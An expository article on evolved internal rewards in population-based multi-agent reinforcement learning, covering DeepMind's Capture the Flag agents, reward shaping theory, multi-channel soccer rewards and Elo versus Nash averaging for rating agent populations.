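# Internal rewards learned by population-based training in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how evolved rewards compare with hand-designed ones

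## Sparse team results, dense rewards and the idea of an internal reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. People usually fix the rule that produces this number before training begins, and such a reward is called hand-designed. In a smaller body of research, the rule also changes during training. Each agent in a population has its own internal reward, and a slower search keeps or changes these rewards according to how well the agents do at the outer objective, which is what the designer wants. Rewards produced by this search are called evolved rewards.

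The best-known example is a set of agents that the AI laboratory DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) reported that the agents won more often than strong human players. They published a later version in *Science* as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019). The agents' outer objective was to win, which is a poor signal to learn from directly.

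### The game and the learning problem

Each of the two teams has a base and a flag. To score, a player touches the opposing team's flag to pick it up, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at home after a delay. A teammate can pick up the dropped flag, or a defender can touch it to send it back. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents in teams of two on randomly generated maps.

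The agents saw roughly what a human player sees, in first person, but at only 84 by 84 pixels. They received 15 frames a second and responded to each with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. A five-minute game therefore took 4,500 steps.

An agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, in light of what the agent has observed so far. Its return from step t onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

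R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Learning means changing the policy so that the expected return goes up.

The usual model for a single agent is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. With several agents it becomes a Markov game, or stochastic game, in which the next state depends on all the agents' actions together and each agent has its own reward function. This makes learning harder. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) point out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that each agent's environment now includes other agents that are also learning, so the same action in the same state can start to have different consequences.

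When a reward arrives, the learner has to work out which earlier actions caused it. This is the credit assignment problem, and Capture the Flag makes it hard in two ways. Thousands of steps separate an action from the result, and teammates share that result, so a player who stands still for five minutes gets the same win as the partner who made every capture. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues address the problem of shared results with difference rewards, which measure one agent's contribution to the performance of the whole group.

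### What remains of a win after 4,500 steps

The most faithful reward for this game would be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, given only at the end. Jaderberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. At the first action of a 4,500-step match, the final +1 therefore has a weight of 0.99 to the power of 4,500, which works out to about 2×10⁻²⁰. A reward ten seconds (150 steps) away has a weight of about 0.22, and one a minute away has a weight of about 0.0001. With this discount, an agent that learns from the result alone is in effect learning about the last few seconds of play, when there is often little left to decide.

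Raising γ to 0.9999 would solve the problem of distance, because the first action would be credited with about 0.64 of the result (0.9999^4500). But the same +1 or −1 would then attach almost equally to all 4,500 of each player's actions, and it would take an enormous number of matches to tell the good ones from the pointless ones. The problem is worse early in training, when agents move more or less at random and rarely capture a flag, so most matches probably end in draws and give a reward of zero. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent on the result alone, at their usual discount, it learned nothing.

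### Reward shaping and its guarantee

People usually address this problem with reward shaping, which adds rewards for things that seem to lead towards the goal, say a little for picking up the flag and a little more for bringing it home. This often speeds up learning, but it can also fail badly. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They gave it a bonus for progress, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

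Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that rules this out. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and on each move from s to the next state s' add

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 5 while the agent carries the enemy flag and 0 otherwise. Picking up the flag then gives a reward of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Dropping it on the next step gives −5, which is worth −4.95 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel. If the agent holds the flag for longer, it also receives −0.05 on each step of carrying, and the discounted total is still zero once it drops the flag. The agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the flag.

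The general argument works the same way. When the discounted extra rewards are added up along any endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. (In a game that ends, a term for the last state also remains unless that state has potential zero.) The agent cannot influence the potential of the state it starts in, so the shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes something more about the environment.

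With several learners, there may be no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to Nash equilibria by holding every other player's policy fixed and applying the same sum to the remaining player. Potential-based shaping therefore does not change the equilibria of a Markov game, whether it is applied to one player or to all of them.

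Potential-based shaping does affect which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small coordination game. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe branch worth 9 or to a fork where both agents must choose the same action; a match is worth 10 and a mismatch −10. Without shaping, pairs of agents learned to coordinate 72% of the time. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. A potential that favoured the mismatch lowered it to 0%, but the agents settled on the safe branch, which is also an equilibrium, rather than learning to mismatch. Devlin and Kudenko also tried bonuses outside the potential form, giving agents 5, 10 or 30 points for entering certain states, with the 30 on the mismatch. These agents learned to mismatch and received −10 every time.

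So even potential-based shaping can steer players in a team game to a worse outcome, and most practical shaping is not potential-based. Designers tend to attach points to events. Quake III's default scoring, for instance, gives a player one point for picking up the flag and takes nothing back when an opponent tags that player and the flag drops, so a player who keeps losing and recovering the flag keeps earning points. To put such a scheme into potential form, a designer would have to assign a value to every situation in the game, which, as Devlin and colleagues note, takes domain knowledge. The ideal potential would be the true expected return from each state, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train an agent. The original proofs also assumed that the potential stays fixed while the agent learns. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, by Devlin and Kudenko, extends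 them to potentials that change over time, but not to points for events.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped shaping theory's assumption that an added reward should leave the optimal policy unchanged. They wanted a formal account of how evolution, which selects for reproductive success, could produce the hunger, thirst or curiosity that drives an animal from hour to hour.

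Their definition needs four ingredients: a learning agent A, a set of reward functions that it could have, a distribution of environments in which it might live, and a fitness function F. Put the agent into an environment with some reward function r, let it learn for a lifetime, and write down everything that happens as a history h. Fitness F(h) is a single score for that whole history. The optimal reward is then

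r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h),

where the expectation runs over environments and over the lives that the agent might lead in them. Nothing here requires r* to resemble F. The learning algorithm is also part of the definition, so a different learner, or the same one with a longer life, may have a different optimal reward.

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent in a 6 by 6 grid with internal walls, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from life to life. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Its discount factor was 0.99, the same as in Capture the Flag. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink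 thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step.

A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of them over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, using the learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse set that worked best for each. Many rewards that took account of thirst beat every reward that depended on hunger alone and so tracked fitness directly. The simplest choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1.0 and 0.5 in the two states without hunger, which were rare. The difference of 0.04 between the two hungry states amounts to a penalty for thirst, which is not part of the fitness function. Fitness peaked sharply at a difference of 0.04, and some rewards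 made not being thirsty so attractive that the agents hardly ate.

A reward that departs from the goal can serve the goal better when the agent has limited time to learn. With unlimited time, the agent would not need the thirst penalty, because Q-learning eventually converges on the optimal policy and the agent would learn the value of water from the meals that followed. In a life of 75,000 steps, the penalty saves the agent from having to discover that eating depends on drinking, which is true in every one of these environments. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because that differs from life to life. In a second experiment, food sat in closed boxes and, in one condition, did not appear until halfway through life. The best reward in that condition favoured opening boxes from the start, so the agents already had the skill when the food appeared. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal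 Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claimed more generally that a well-designed internal reward can make up for limits in the agent itself.

These are toy worlds with one agent each, and the search was exhaustive. They show that the best reward can differ from the goal. The framework lacks the kind of guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. A reward counts as good only because agents that learned from it scored well in the environments where they were tested.

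### Learning on one signal, selecting on another

Jaderberg and colleagues applied the same scheme to a team game. Fitness is the probability that the agent's team wins. Each agent has its own internal reward function, based on the points that players see on the scoreboard for events such as captures and tags.

Training then runs on two levels. In the inner loop, an agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to adjust its policy so that it collects more of its current internal reward. The slower outer loop compares agents by the matches they win and changes their internal rewards, along with settings such as the learning rate, so that the policies the inner loop produces win more often. In Jaderberg and colleagues' formulation, the inner loop's reward does not include the final result of the match.

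This avoids the discounting problem. The inner loop handles events a few seconds away, where a weight of 0.22 is large enough to learn from. The outer loop does not discount anything within a match, because it scores whole agents and does not need to identify which of 4,500 actions decided the game. However, each match gives the outer loop only one result, so it can search over a modest set of numbers but could not set the weights of a neural network.

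Singh and colleagues could run complete lifetimes for all 3,240 of their candidate rewards. In Capture the Flag, one agent trained for about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of continuous play, so a full training run for each candidate was not feasible even for a modest set. Jaderberg and colleagues instead changed the rewards while the agents were still learning, using population-based training, in which weaker agents copy stronger ones and then vary what they have copied.

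## Choosing what the internal reward may depend on

Population-based training changes the numbers in an agent's reward, but people still choose which signals those numbers apply to. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on thirst, and their search found a penalty for it. The search could not have found that penalty if the reward had depended only on hunger.

### Thirteen events in Capture the Flag

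Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent a reward of the form

r_t = w(ρ_t),

where ρ_t (rho) records the game event, if any, that the player is credited with or affected by at step t, and w is a look-up table with one number for each of 13 events. On most steps nothing on the list happens and the reward is zero. The researchers also gave each event a preset sign, positive for events that should help the team and negative for events that should hurt it. For comparison, they trained other agents on a hand-designed reward, the default points of Quake III Arena.

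| Event, from the player's point of view | Preset sign | Quake's default points |
|---|---|---|
| I capture the flag | + | 6 |
| My teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| I tag an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| I tag an opponent who does not have the flag | + | 1 |
| I pick up the flag | + | 1 |
| I return our flag | + | 1 |
| My teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| My teammate returns our flag | + | 0 |
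| An opponent tags me while I have the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags me while I do not have the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents capture our flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up our flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

Only the three kinds of capture decide a match. The other ten events matter because they lead to captures or prevent them, so they have the same role as thirst in the grid world.

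Under Quake's default points, a player never loses points, because all five events with a negative sign are worth zero, including a capture by the opponents. A player whose team draws 5–5 therefore gets at least 25 points from captures, while a player whose team wins 1–0 gets 5 or 6. The points also do little to separate a useful player from an idle one, since the scorer of a capture gets 6 and a partner who stood still gets 5. An evolved table can put a heavy penalty on the opponents' captures and shift weight between what the player does and what the teammate does.

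The internal reward cannot depend on anything missing from the list of events. The list includes tags by and against the player, but not tags by or against the teammate. An agent that protects a teammate carrying the flag gets no reward for it until the teammate scores. The list also omits the score, the time left, and players' positions. An agent can still learn to take these into account, but only if doing so leads to events on the list.

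No choice of weights can reproduce the outer objective exactly. The closest is probably to reward each capture by the player's team, penalize each capture by the opponents by the same amount, and keep the other weights near zero. This measures the difference in captures, so a 5–0 win counts five times as much as a 1–0 win, although the outer objective treats them alike.

### Starting weights and fixed signs

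Each agent's table starts from the preset signs. If p_i is the sign of event i, written as +1 or −1, the starting weight is

w_i = ε·p_i,

where ε is a random number between 0.1 and 10. Its distribution is log-uniform, which means that equal ratios are equally likely: ε falls between 0.1 and 1 as often as between 1 and 10.

Jaderberg and colleagues say they sampled the starting table independently for each agent, but they do not make clear whether an agent draws one ε for the whole table or a new one for each event. If each event gets its own draw, some agents would start with one event weighted up to 100 times as heavily as another, and the population would contain many different rewards from the beginning. If an agent draws only once, all 13 weights in its table would have the same size, and two agents' tables would differ only in scale.

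Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy earns the most reward. It can still change what an agent learns, because larger rewards reduce the relative weight of other terms in the training objective, such as one that encourages varied actions. So the agents would learn differently even with a single ε, but any difference in how they valued the events would have to come from later changes.

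Those changes are small. When an agent copies a stronger one, it sometimes raises or lowers an inherited weight by 20%. Ten increases take a weight from 1 to about 6.2, and 20 decreases take it to about 0.01. The weight always stays positive, because each change multiplies it by 1.2 or 0.8. The outer loop can therefore make an event almost irrelevant, but it cannot correct the event's sign if the designers chose the wrong one.

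Most of the signs look safe, but at least one is questionable. Being tagged could occasionally be the quickest way back to defend for a player who is deep in enemy territory without the flag while an opponent threatens the flag at home. It is probably still bad on average, and a table with one weight for the event can only reflect the average. But if the average effect were positive, this search could not give the event a positive weight.

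### How much the designers' list gives away

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, a post on DeepMind's website, wrote that the agents "are never told anything about the rules of the game". This is a fair description of what the policy receives. It gets images, its own previous action and the previous reward, but no description of the rules and no direct access to the 13 events. (Because the previous reward is one of its inputs, a change to the table also slightly changes what the agent observes.)

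Training as a whole does use knowledge of the rules. With 13 events there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible patterns of signs, and the designers chose one that makes sense to anyone who knows the game. Under a random pattern, many agents would start with a penalty for capturing the flag, and the outer loop would have to correct this using only match results. The event list also contains knowledge, because it separates a tag on a flag carrier from a tag on anyone else, a distinction someone would make only if they already suspected it was important.

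Although ρ comes from the scoreboard, seven of the 13 events are worth nothing under the game's default scoring, so the default score alone would not reveal that they had happened. Jaderberg and colleagues write that learning the table removes the need for manual reward shaping. It removes the need to choose the size of each weight, which is the hard part to do by hand, but people still chose the events and the signs.

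This also complicates the comparison with Quake's default points. An evolved reward starts with nonzero weights on 13 events, while the default points cover six. Some of the evolved reward's advantage could come from the longer list and the penalties rather than from evolution. Training agents on fixed weights of +1 and −1 for all 13 events would be a good test, but none of the comparison agents that Jaderberg and colleagues describe had such a reward.

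### Scoring the same play twice

An example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a red player picks up the blue flag, and a blue player tags them and returns it. The other blue player then takes the red flag. After respawning, the red player tags the opponent who isn't carrying the flag, and the carrier reaches the blue base and scores. The table below shows the red player's undiscounted rewards for these events under Quake's default points and under a set of weights invented for this example.

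| Event | Quake's points | Invented weights |
|---|---|---|
| I pick up the flag | 1 | 0.5 |
| An opponent tags me while I have the flag | 0 | −1 |
| The opponents return their flag | 0 | −0.5 |
| The opponents pick up our flag | 0 | −1 |
| I tag an opponent who does not have the flag | 1 | 0.5 |
| The opponents capture our flag | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 2 | −5.5 |

The red team is now a capture behind, but under Quake's points the player comes out ahead.

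Learning depends on how the reward ranks the player's options, so a negative total matters little by itself. In the earlier example, suppose the blue player has just taken the red flag and the red player has two options. The red player can defend by tagging the carrier and returning the flag, or can let the blue player score, which puts the red flag back at its base, and then pick up the blue flag and score in return. Both options end with the same difference in captures as before.

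Quake's points give 2 + 1 = 3 for defending and 1 + 6 = 7 for trading captures, so the player should trade. Suppose the invented weights also give 2 for tagging a carrier, 1 for returning the flag and 4 for a capture. Defending is still worth 3, but trading is worth only −4 + 0.5 + 4 = 0.5, so the player should defend. Both options leave the teams level, so this example doesn't show that defending wins more matches. The outer loop can test whether it does by comparing agents with different weights.

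The example left out discounting, which weakens the penalty for the opponents' capture. The same discount factor of 0.99 applied to every event. If the blue player needs 20 seconds (300 steps) to carry the flag home, the −4 is discounted to about −0.2 at the moment of the pick-up, a smaller penalty than the −1 for the pick-up itself. Evolution could offset this by raising the weight of the capture penalty, but that would also increase its effect in the last few seconds before the capture, when it is already large.

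### A separate horizon for each reward

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, dealt with this by giving each part of the reward its own discount factor. They trained teams of two to play simplified soccer in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each player has a round body, a head and two fixed arms, and chooses an action every 0.05 seconds. A match ends when either team scores or after 45 seconds (900 steps).

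The internal reward has four parts, which Liu and colleagues call channels:

- a reward for scoring a goal;
- a penalty for conceding one;
- the player's speed towards the ball, or zero if the player is moving away from it;
- the ball's speed towards the centre of the opponents' goal.

The goal and penalty terms are sparse. Because the first goal ends the match, together they are equivalent to its result, so this reward can include the outer objective, which the table in Capture the Flag cannot. The two speed terms are dense and give the player a learning signal on almost every step.

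If r_j is the reward in channel j, α_j its weight and γ_j its discount factor, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

Σ_j α_j Σ_t γ_j^t r_j,

where the inner sum runs over the steps of the match and the outer sum over the four channels. Population-based training adjusts both the weights and the discount factors. With one discount factor for everything, γ_j would be the same in every channel and only the weights could differ.

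Two hypothetical cases show what the separate factors add. In one, a player would score 30 seconds from now. In the other, a player moves towards the ball at an average of 1 metre per second for a whole match. The figures below are calculated from the length of a step, before any weights are applied.

| Discount factor | Value now of a goal worth 1, 30 seconds away | Total for moving towards the ball all match |
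|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00000000000004 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.55 | 594 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the goal is too far away to affect the player's behaviour. A factor of 0.999 fixes this, but if it also applies to the dense reward for running after the ball, the goal needs a weight more than 1,000 times larger than the running reward's to balance it. With 0.999 for the goal and 0.95 for the running, a weight about 36 times larger is enough. The dense reward can then stay fairly large, which helps at the start of training, when players almost never score and need a reward for approaching the ball.

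In this game, a long horizon on the dense reward also gives a player reason to prolong the match, because a goal ends the match and the player stops earning reward for running. A player who scores right at the start gives up as much as 594 units of running reward under a discount factor of 0.999, but at most 20 under a factor of 0.95, so the shorter horizon makes this incentive much weaker. The shorter horizon also makes the reward easier to predict, since the player only needs to estimate what will happen in the next second or so. When Liu and colleagues let the discount factors evolve, the horizon grew longer for goals and for moving the ball towards goal, and shorter for running to the ball.

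Neither dense reward comes with the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. The reward for running to the ball is more worrying because a player who moves away gets zero rather than a penalty. They can therefore back off and approach again for more reward, much like the agent that rode its bicycle in a loop. If moving away were penalised as much as approaching is rewarded, then with a stationary ball and little discounting the reward would behave much like a potential based on distance, and running back and forth would bring no net reward. Liu and colleagues accepted this kind of risk. They write that their dense rewards would lead to degenerate behaviour if badly scaled, and they relied on selection by match results to keep the scale right.

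The dense rewards are also individual. None of them depends on passing or on the teammate's position, partly because it is hard to design a reward that produces good cooperation. With a purely shared reward, one player may learn to play reasonably well before the other, whose exploration then interferes and lowers the reward for both. With individual rewards for simple skills, each player can learn to move and kick without waiting for the team to succeed.

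As in Capture the Flag, each change scales a weight up or down by 20%, so a weight keeps its initial sign. Liu and colleagues also kept the discount factors within a fixed range, because a 20% increase would raise 0.99 to about 1.19, and a factor above 1 makes later rewards count for more than earlier ones.

### Tables, channels, networks and programs

With tables and channels, people choose most of the reward's structure, but a neural network or program code can leave more of it to the search.

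| Form of reward | What it can express | How easy it is to read |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | A fixed value for each event on a list | Easy: one number per event |
| Weighted channels | Values for events and for continuous quantities such as speed, each with its own horizon | Fairly easy: a weight and a discount factor per channel, plus the definition of each channel |
| Neural network | Values that depend on combinations of its inputs | Hard: one has to try different inputs and see what comes out |
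| Program code | Conditions, calculations and memory of past events | Easy if the program is short, harder as it grows |

A table's main weakness is that it ignores context. Losing the flag with ten seconds left is much worse for a team that leads by one than for a team that leads by five, but the table gives both the same penalty. Designers can account for context by splitting events. Separating the 13 events by whether the team is ahead, level or behind makes 39, and separating those by whether the team's own flag is at its base makes 78. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of weights, and each weight gets less testing because its event happens less often.

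A network needs fewer additional numbers to handle extra conditions. One with 13 inputs, a single layer of 16 hidden units and one output has 241 adjustable numbers, and each extra input adds only 16. That is many more than the original 13, but still tiny compared with the network that controls the agent. The network also doesn't fix whether each event is rewarded or penalized. It could learn that being tagged is sometimes useful, but it could also start out rewarding the wrong things, and nobody would see this from its weights alone. A program can state the same sort of condition explicitly, for instance by doubling the penalty for losing the flag when the team leads by one and time is short. But the number of possible programs is enormous, and most small changes to a program's text break it or change its meaning, so adjusting by 20% at a time will not work.

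Even a table of event weights doesn't show how much each event contributes to the total reward, because that also depends on how often the event happens. If a player tags 40 opponents in a match and captures one flag, a weight of 0.1 for a tag contributes as much as a weight of 4 for a capture. These frequencies change as the agent learns, so the same 13 weights can encourage different behaviour early and late in training.

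## Measuring which agents win

The outer loop selects agents by how often they win. In a one-player game, running enough games would give an accurate win rate, but in Capture the Flag an agent's results also depend on its partner and opponents. All 30 agents in Jaderberg and colleagues' population also kept learning, so a win rate from earlier in training reflects players that have since changed.

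Jaderberg and colleagues scored each agent with a single number rather than recording how every pair of agents did against every other pair. Thirty agents can form 82,215 different two-on-two matches. At 450,000 games per agent, training took roughly 3.4 million games in total, or 41 per match-up if they were spread evenly. The agents would have changed a great deal between the first and last of those 41 games.

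### A rating for each player and a sum for each team

That number is an Elo rating, a system designed for chess. If players i and j have ratings ψ_i and ψ_j, the probability that i beats j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ψ_i − ψ_j)/400)).

Equivalently, the odds of winning are 10^(difference/400). A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance.

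To extend the formula to teams, Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings. Let m_i be the number of times agent i appears in the blue team minus the number of times it appears in the red team. Then ψ·m, the sum of ψ_i·m_i over all agents, is blue's total minus red's, and

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−ψ·m/400)).

If two players rated 1200 face two rated 1100, the team totals are 2400 and 2200. The 200-point difference gives the higher-rated team a 76% chance of winning, compared with 64% when one 1200 player faces one 1100 player. Replacing an 1100 player with a 1200 player multiplies the team's odds of winning by 1.78, whoever the partner is.

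The last part is a strong assumption. Two agents that both tend to stay at home and defend might do badly together, even if each would do well with an attacker. The outer loop depends heavily on it. To decide whether one agent should copy another, Jaderberg and colleagues estimated how two copies of the first would do against two copies of the second. But they drew the four players in each training game without replacement, so no agent ever played alongside itself, and fitness was a prediction about a kind of match that training did not include. Near-copies could still meet shortly after one agent had copied another.

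In the soccer study, Liu and colleagues averaged the players' ratings instead of summing them. With a fixed team size this only changes the scale of the ratings, but the two rules give different predictions when the team size changes. With four players a side, rated 1200 on one team and 1100 on the other, the sum gives the stronger team a 91% chance of winning and the average gives it 64%. *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games* (2021) compared several ways to combine players' ratings on more than 100,000 online matches, and concluded that predicting team results needs methods that also account for factors such as strategy.

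There are also two ways to obtain the ratings. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for the set of ratings that made the observed results most likely, with a draw counting as half a win. Only differences between ratings matter, so they fixed the scale by setting one of Quake's scripted players, Bot 4, to 1000. Liu and colleagues updated the ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score).

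The soccer experiments used a K of 0.1 because results were so random, whereas chess traditionally uses 16 or 32. A smaller K makes ratings steadier but slower to reflect changes in skill. By a rough calculation for one-on-one games between equals, the rating of a player with constant skill fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points when K is 32 and about 3 points when K is 0.1. After a real improvement, the rating would need about 22 games to cover nearly two-thirds of the gap when K is 32, and about 7,000 when K is 0.1.

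### Choosing who plays whom

Ratings also decided which agents met in training. For each game, Jaderberg and colleagues picked one agent at random and then drew three more, giving each candidate a weight proportional to

exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6,

where p is the estimated probability that the first agent beats the candidate. This is a normal curve centred on an even match. They then split the four players into teams at random, so agents of similar skill became teammates as well as opponents.

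Players learn little from a game whose result is nearly certain, because they will win or lose almost regardless of what they do. The game also gives the outer loop little information, since an expected result barely changes the ratings. Drawing players at random, rather than always taking the closest match, gives each agent more varied partners and opponents.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a gentler rule from prioritised fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against frozen opponents. One version weights each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. The table shows how often each rule picks a candidate, relative to how often it picks an equally strong one.

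| Agent's chance of beating the candidate | Normal curve, σ = 1/6 | x(1 − x) | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64% | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 76% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues used the uniform rule, drawing four of their 32 agents for each match regardless of rating. This probably produced more one-sided games, but strong and weak agents met regularly. Under the normal curve they rarely meet, so comparing the top and bottom of the population mostly depends on chains of results through the agents in between. Those chains are reliable only if advantages add up as Elo assumes.

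### When advantages do not add up

Agents' advantages over one another often don't add up. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Adding the first two advantages by multiplying their odds predicts that A beats C only 57% of the time, which gets the order right but greatly underestimates A's advantage. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are largely transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) but that the advantages are not additive.

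Cycles are a worse problem because no ranking fits them. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined two versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (A and B here) and another Go program, Zen. A beat B 70% of the time, B beat Zen every time, and Zen beat A 60% of the time. The Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

Liu and colleagues ran a million soccer matches among ten trained teams and found a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. On Elo, B came first with 1084 points, C second with 1069 and A fifth with 1016. Liu and colleagues write that these ratings imply a 62% chance for B against A (the standard formula gives about 60%), although A did better when the two teams played.

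A came fifth because an Elo rating reflects results against every team in the tournament. If draws are ignored, A and C did about equally well within the trio, so most of the 52-point gap between them probably came from games against the other seven teams. C may have been better at beating teams that none of the top teams would lose to.

*VGC-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that play competitive Pokémon, found a cycle of the same kind. Agents from different training methods played 100 games per pairing. When all of them used a single Pokémon team, an agent trained by fictitious play won 83 to 17 against one that had first imitated human games. The imitation-trained agent won 83 to 17 against an agent trained by double oracle, which beat the fictitious-play agent 62 to 38. The cycle was visible only because the researchers recorded each pairing separately.

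### Copies can change the ranking

Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent's Elo rating also goes up when the population contains more copies of an agent it beats. This weakness matters a great deal for population-based training, which copies agents all the time.

In one example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B another easy opponent and A another hard one. If every pair plays equally often, refitting the ratings puts B about 180 points above A and gives B a 74% chance of beating A, although B still loses to A 99% of the time. An outer loop that used these ratings could replace A's policy and internal reward with copies of B's. Once B had spread, A would have many easy opponents, but the copying might already have eliminated A from the population.

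### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with both cycles and copies. The method uses a game in which two people each choose a mix of agents, for instance half A and half B, and each enters an agent drawn at random from their mix. Each person's payoff is the expected logarithm of the odds that their agent wins. There is always at least one mix that no other mix can beat on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If several mixes qualify, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's score is its expected payoff against that mix, so results against agents outside the mix don't count.

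For the soccer cycle, treating the three percentages as win probabilities and leaving out the other seven teams gives log-odds of 0.39 for A over B, 0.90 for B over C and 0.63 for C over A. In a cycle of three, each team's weight is proportional to the log-odds in the match between the other two. A therefore gets 0.90/(0.90 + 0.63 + 0.39), or 47%, B gets 33% and C gets 20%. Against this mix, B's expected payoff is −0.39 × 0.47 + 0.90 × 0.20, which is zero apart from rounding, and A and C also have an expected payoff of zero. A, which Elo ranked fifth, gets the largest weight because B would otherwise gain from its large advantage over C, not because A is the best team.

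Liu and colleagues applied Nash averaging to their ten teams, and only A, B and C received any weight. The percentages count draws as successes, so B could have won more of its games against A than it lost if more than about 19% of them were draws. The Nash weights settle this doubt, because three teams can share the weight only if they form a cycle or are exactly level in the results used for the calculation. Liu and colleagues then used the three teams as fixed evaluators and scored later agents by their expected goal difference against them, weighted by the equilibrium.

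Adding copies of an agent does not change the ratings here. In the example with two Cs, A and B each keep a third of the weight, the two Cs get a sixth each, and every agent still scores zero. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends this property to games with more than two players or without strictly opposed interests, using a rating that always exists and is unique.

Nash averaging would still be awkward as the fitness measure inside a training run, because it needs a reliable result for every pairing while the agents keep changing. The equilibrium can also change abruptly. In another of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a tiny change in the win rates moves it from an even split between two agents to just one of them. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems when comparing agents whose strengths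 vary by task. It corrects the estimated results for missing comparisons and adds a term to the game that makes the equilibrium unique and prevents abrupt changes.

Single ratings remain common because they need much less data. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle rank language models across ten games by fitting one rating per model with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as Elo.

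### How bad fitness shows up

If fitness is noisy, the outer loop copies lucky agents. With 100 games between two equal players, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo points. Plomecka and colleagues measure this uncertainty by resampling the matches 500 times and refitting the ratings to each sample. They also schedule fewer new games for a pair only once they are more than 95% confident which model is stronger. An outer loop could apply a similar test before replacing one agent with another. The replacement rules in Capture the Flag and soccer used the estimated win probability without a margin for its uncertainty, although the small K in soccer would have smoothed out much of the noise.

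If results are cyclic, the population can keep changing without getting better overall, as each style of play spreads and then loses to the next. A table of results for every pairing will show this, but ratings alone will not. The table is particularly useful if it includes saved agents from earlier in training, because a newer agent losing to an older one it should beat is a warning sign.

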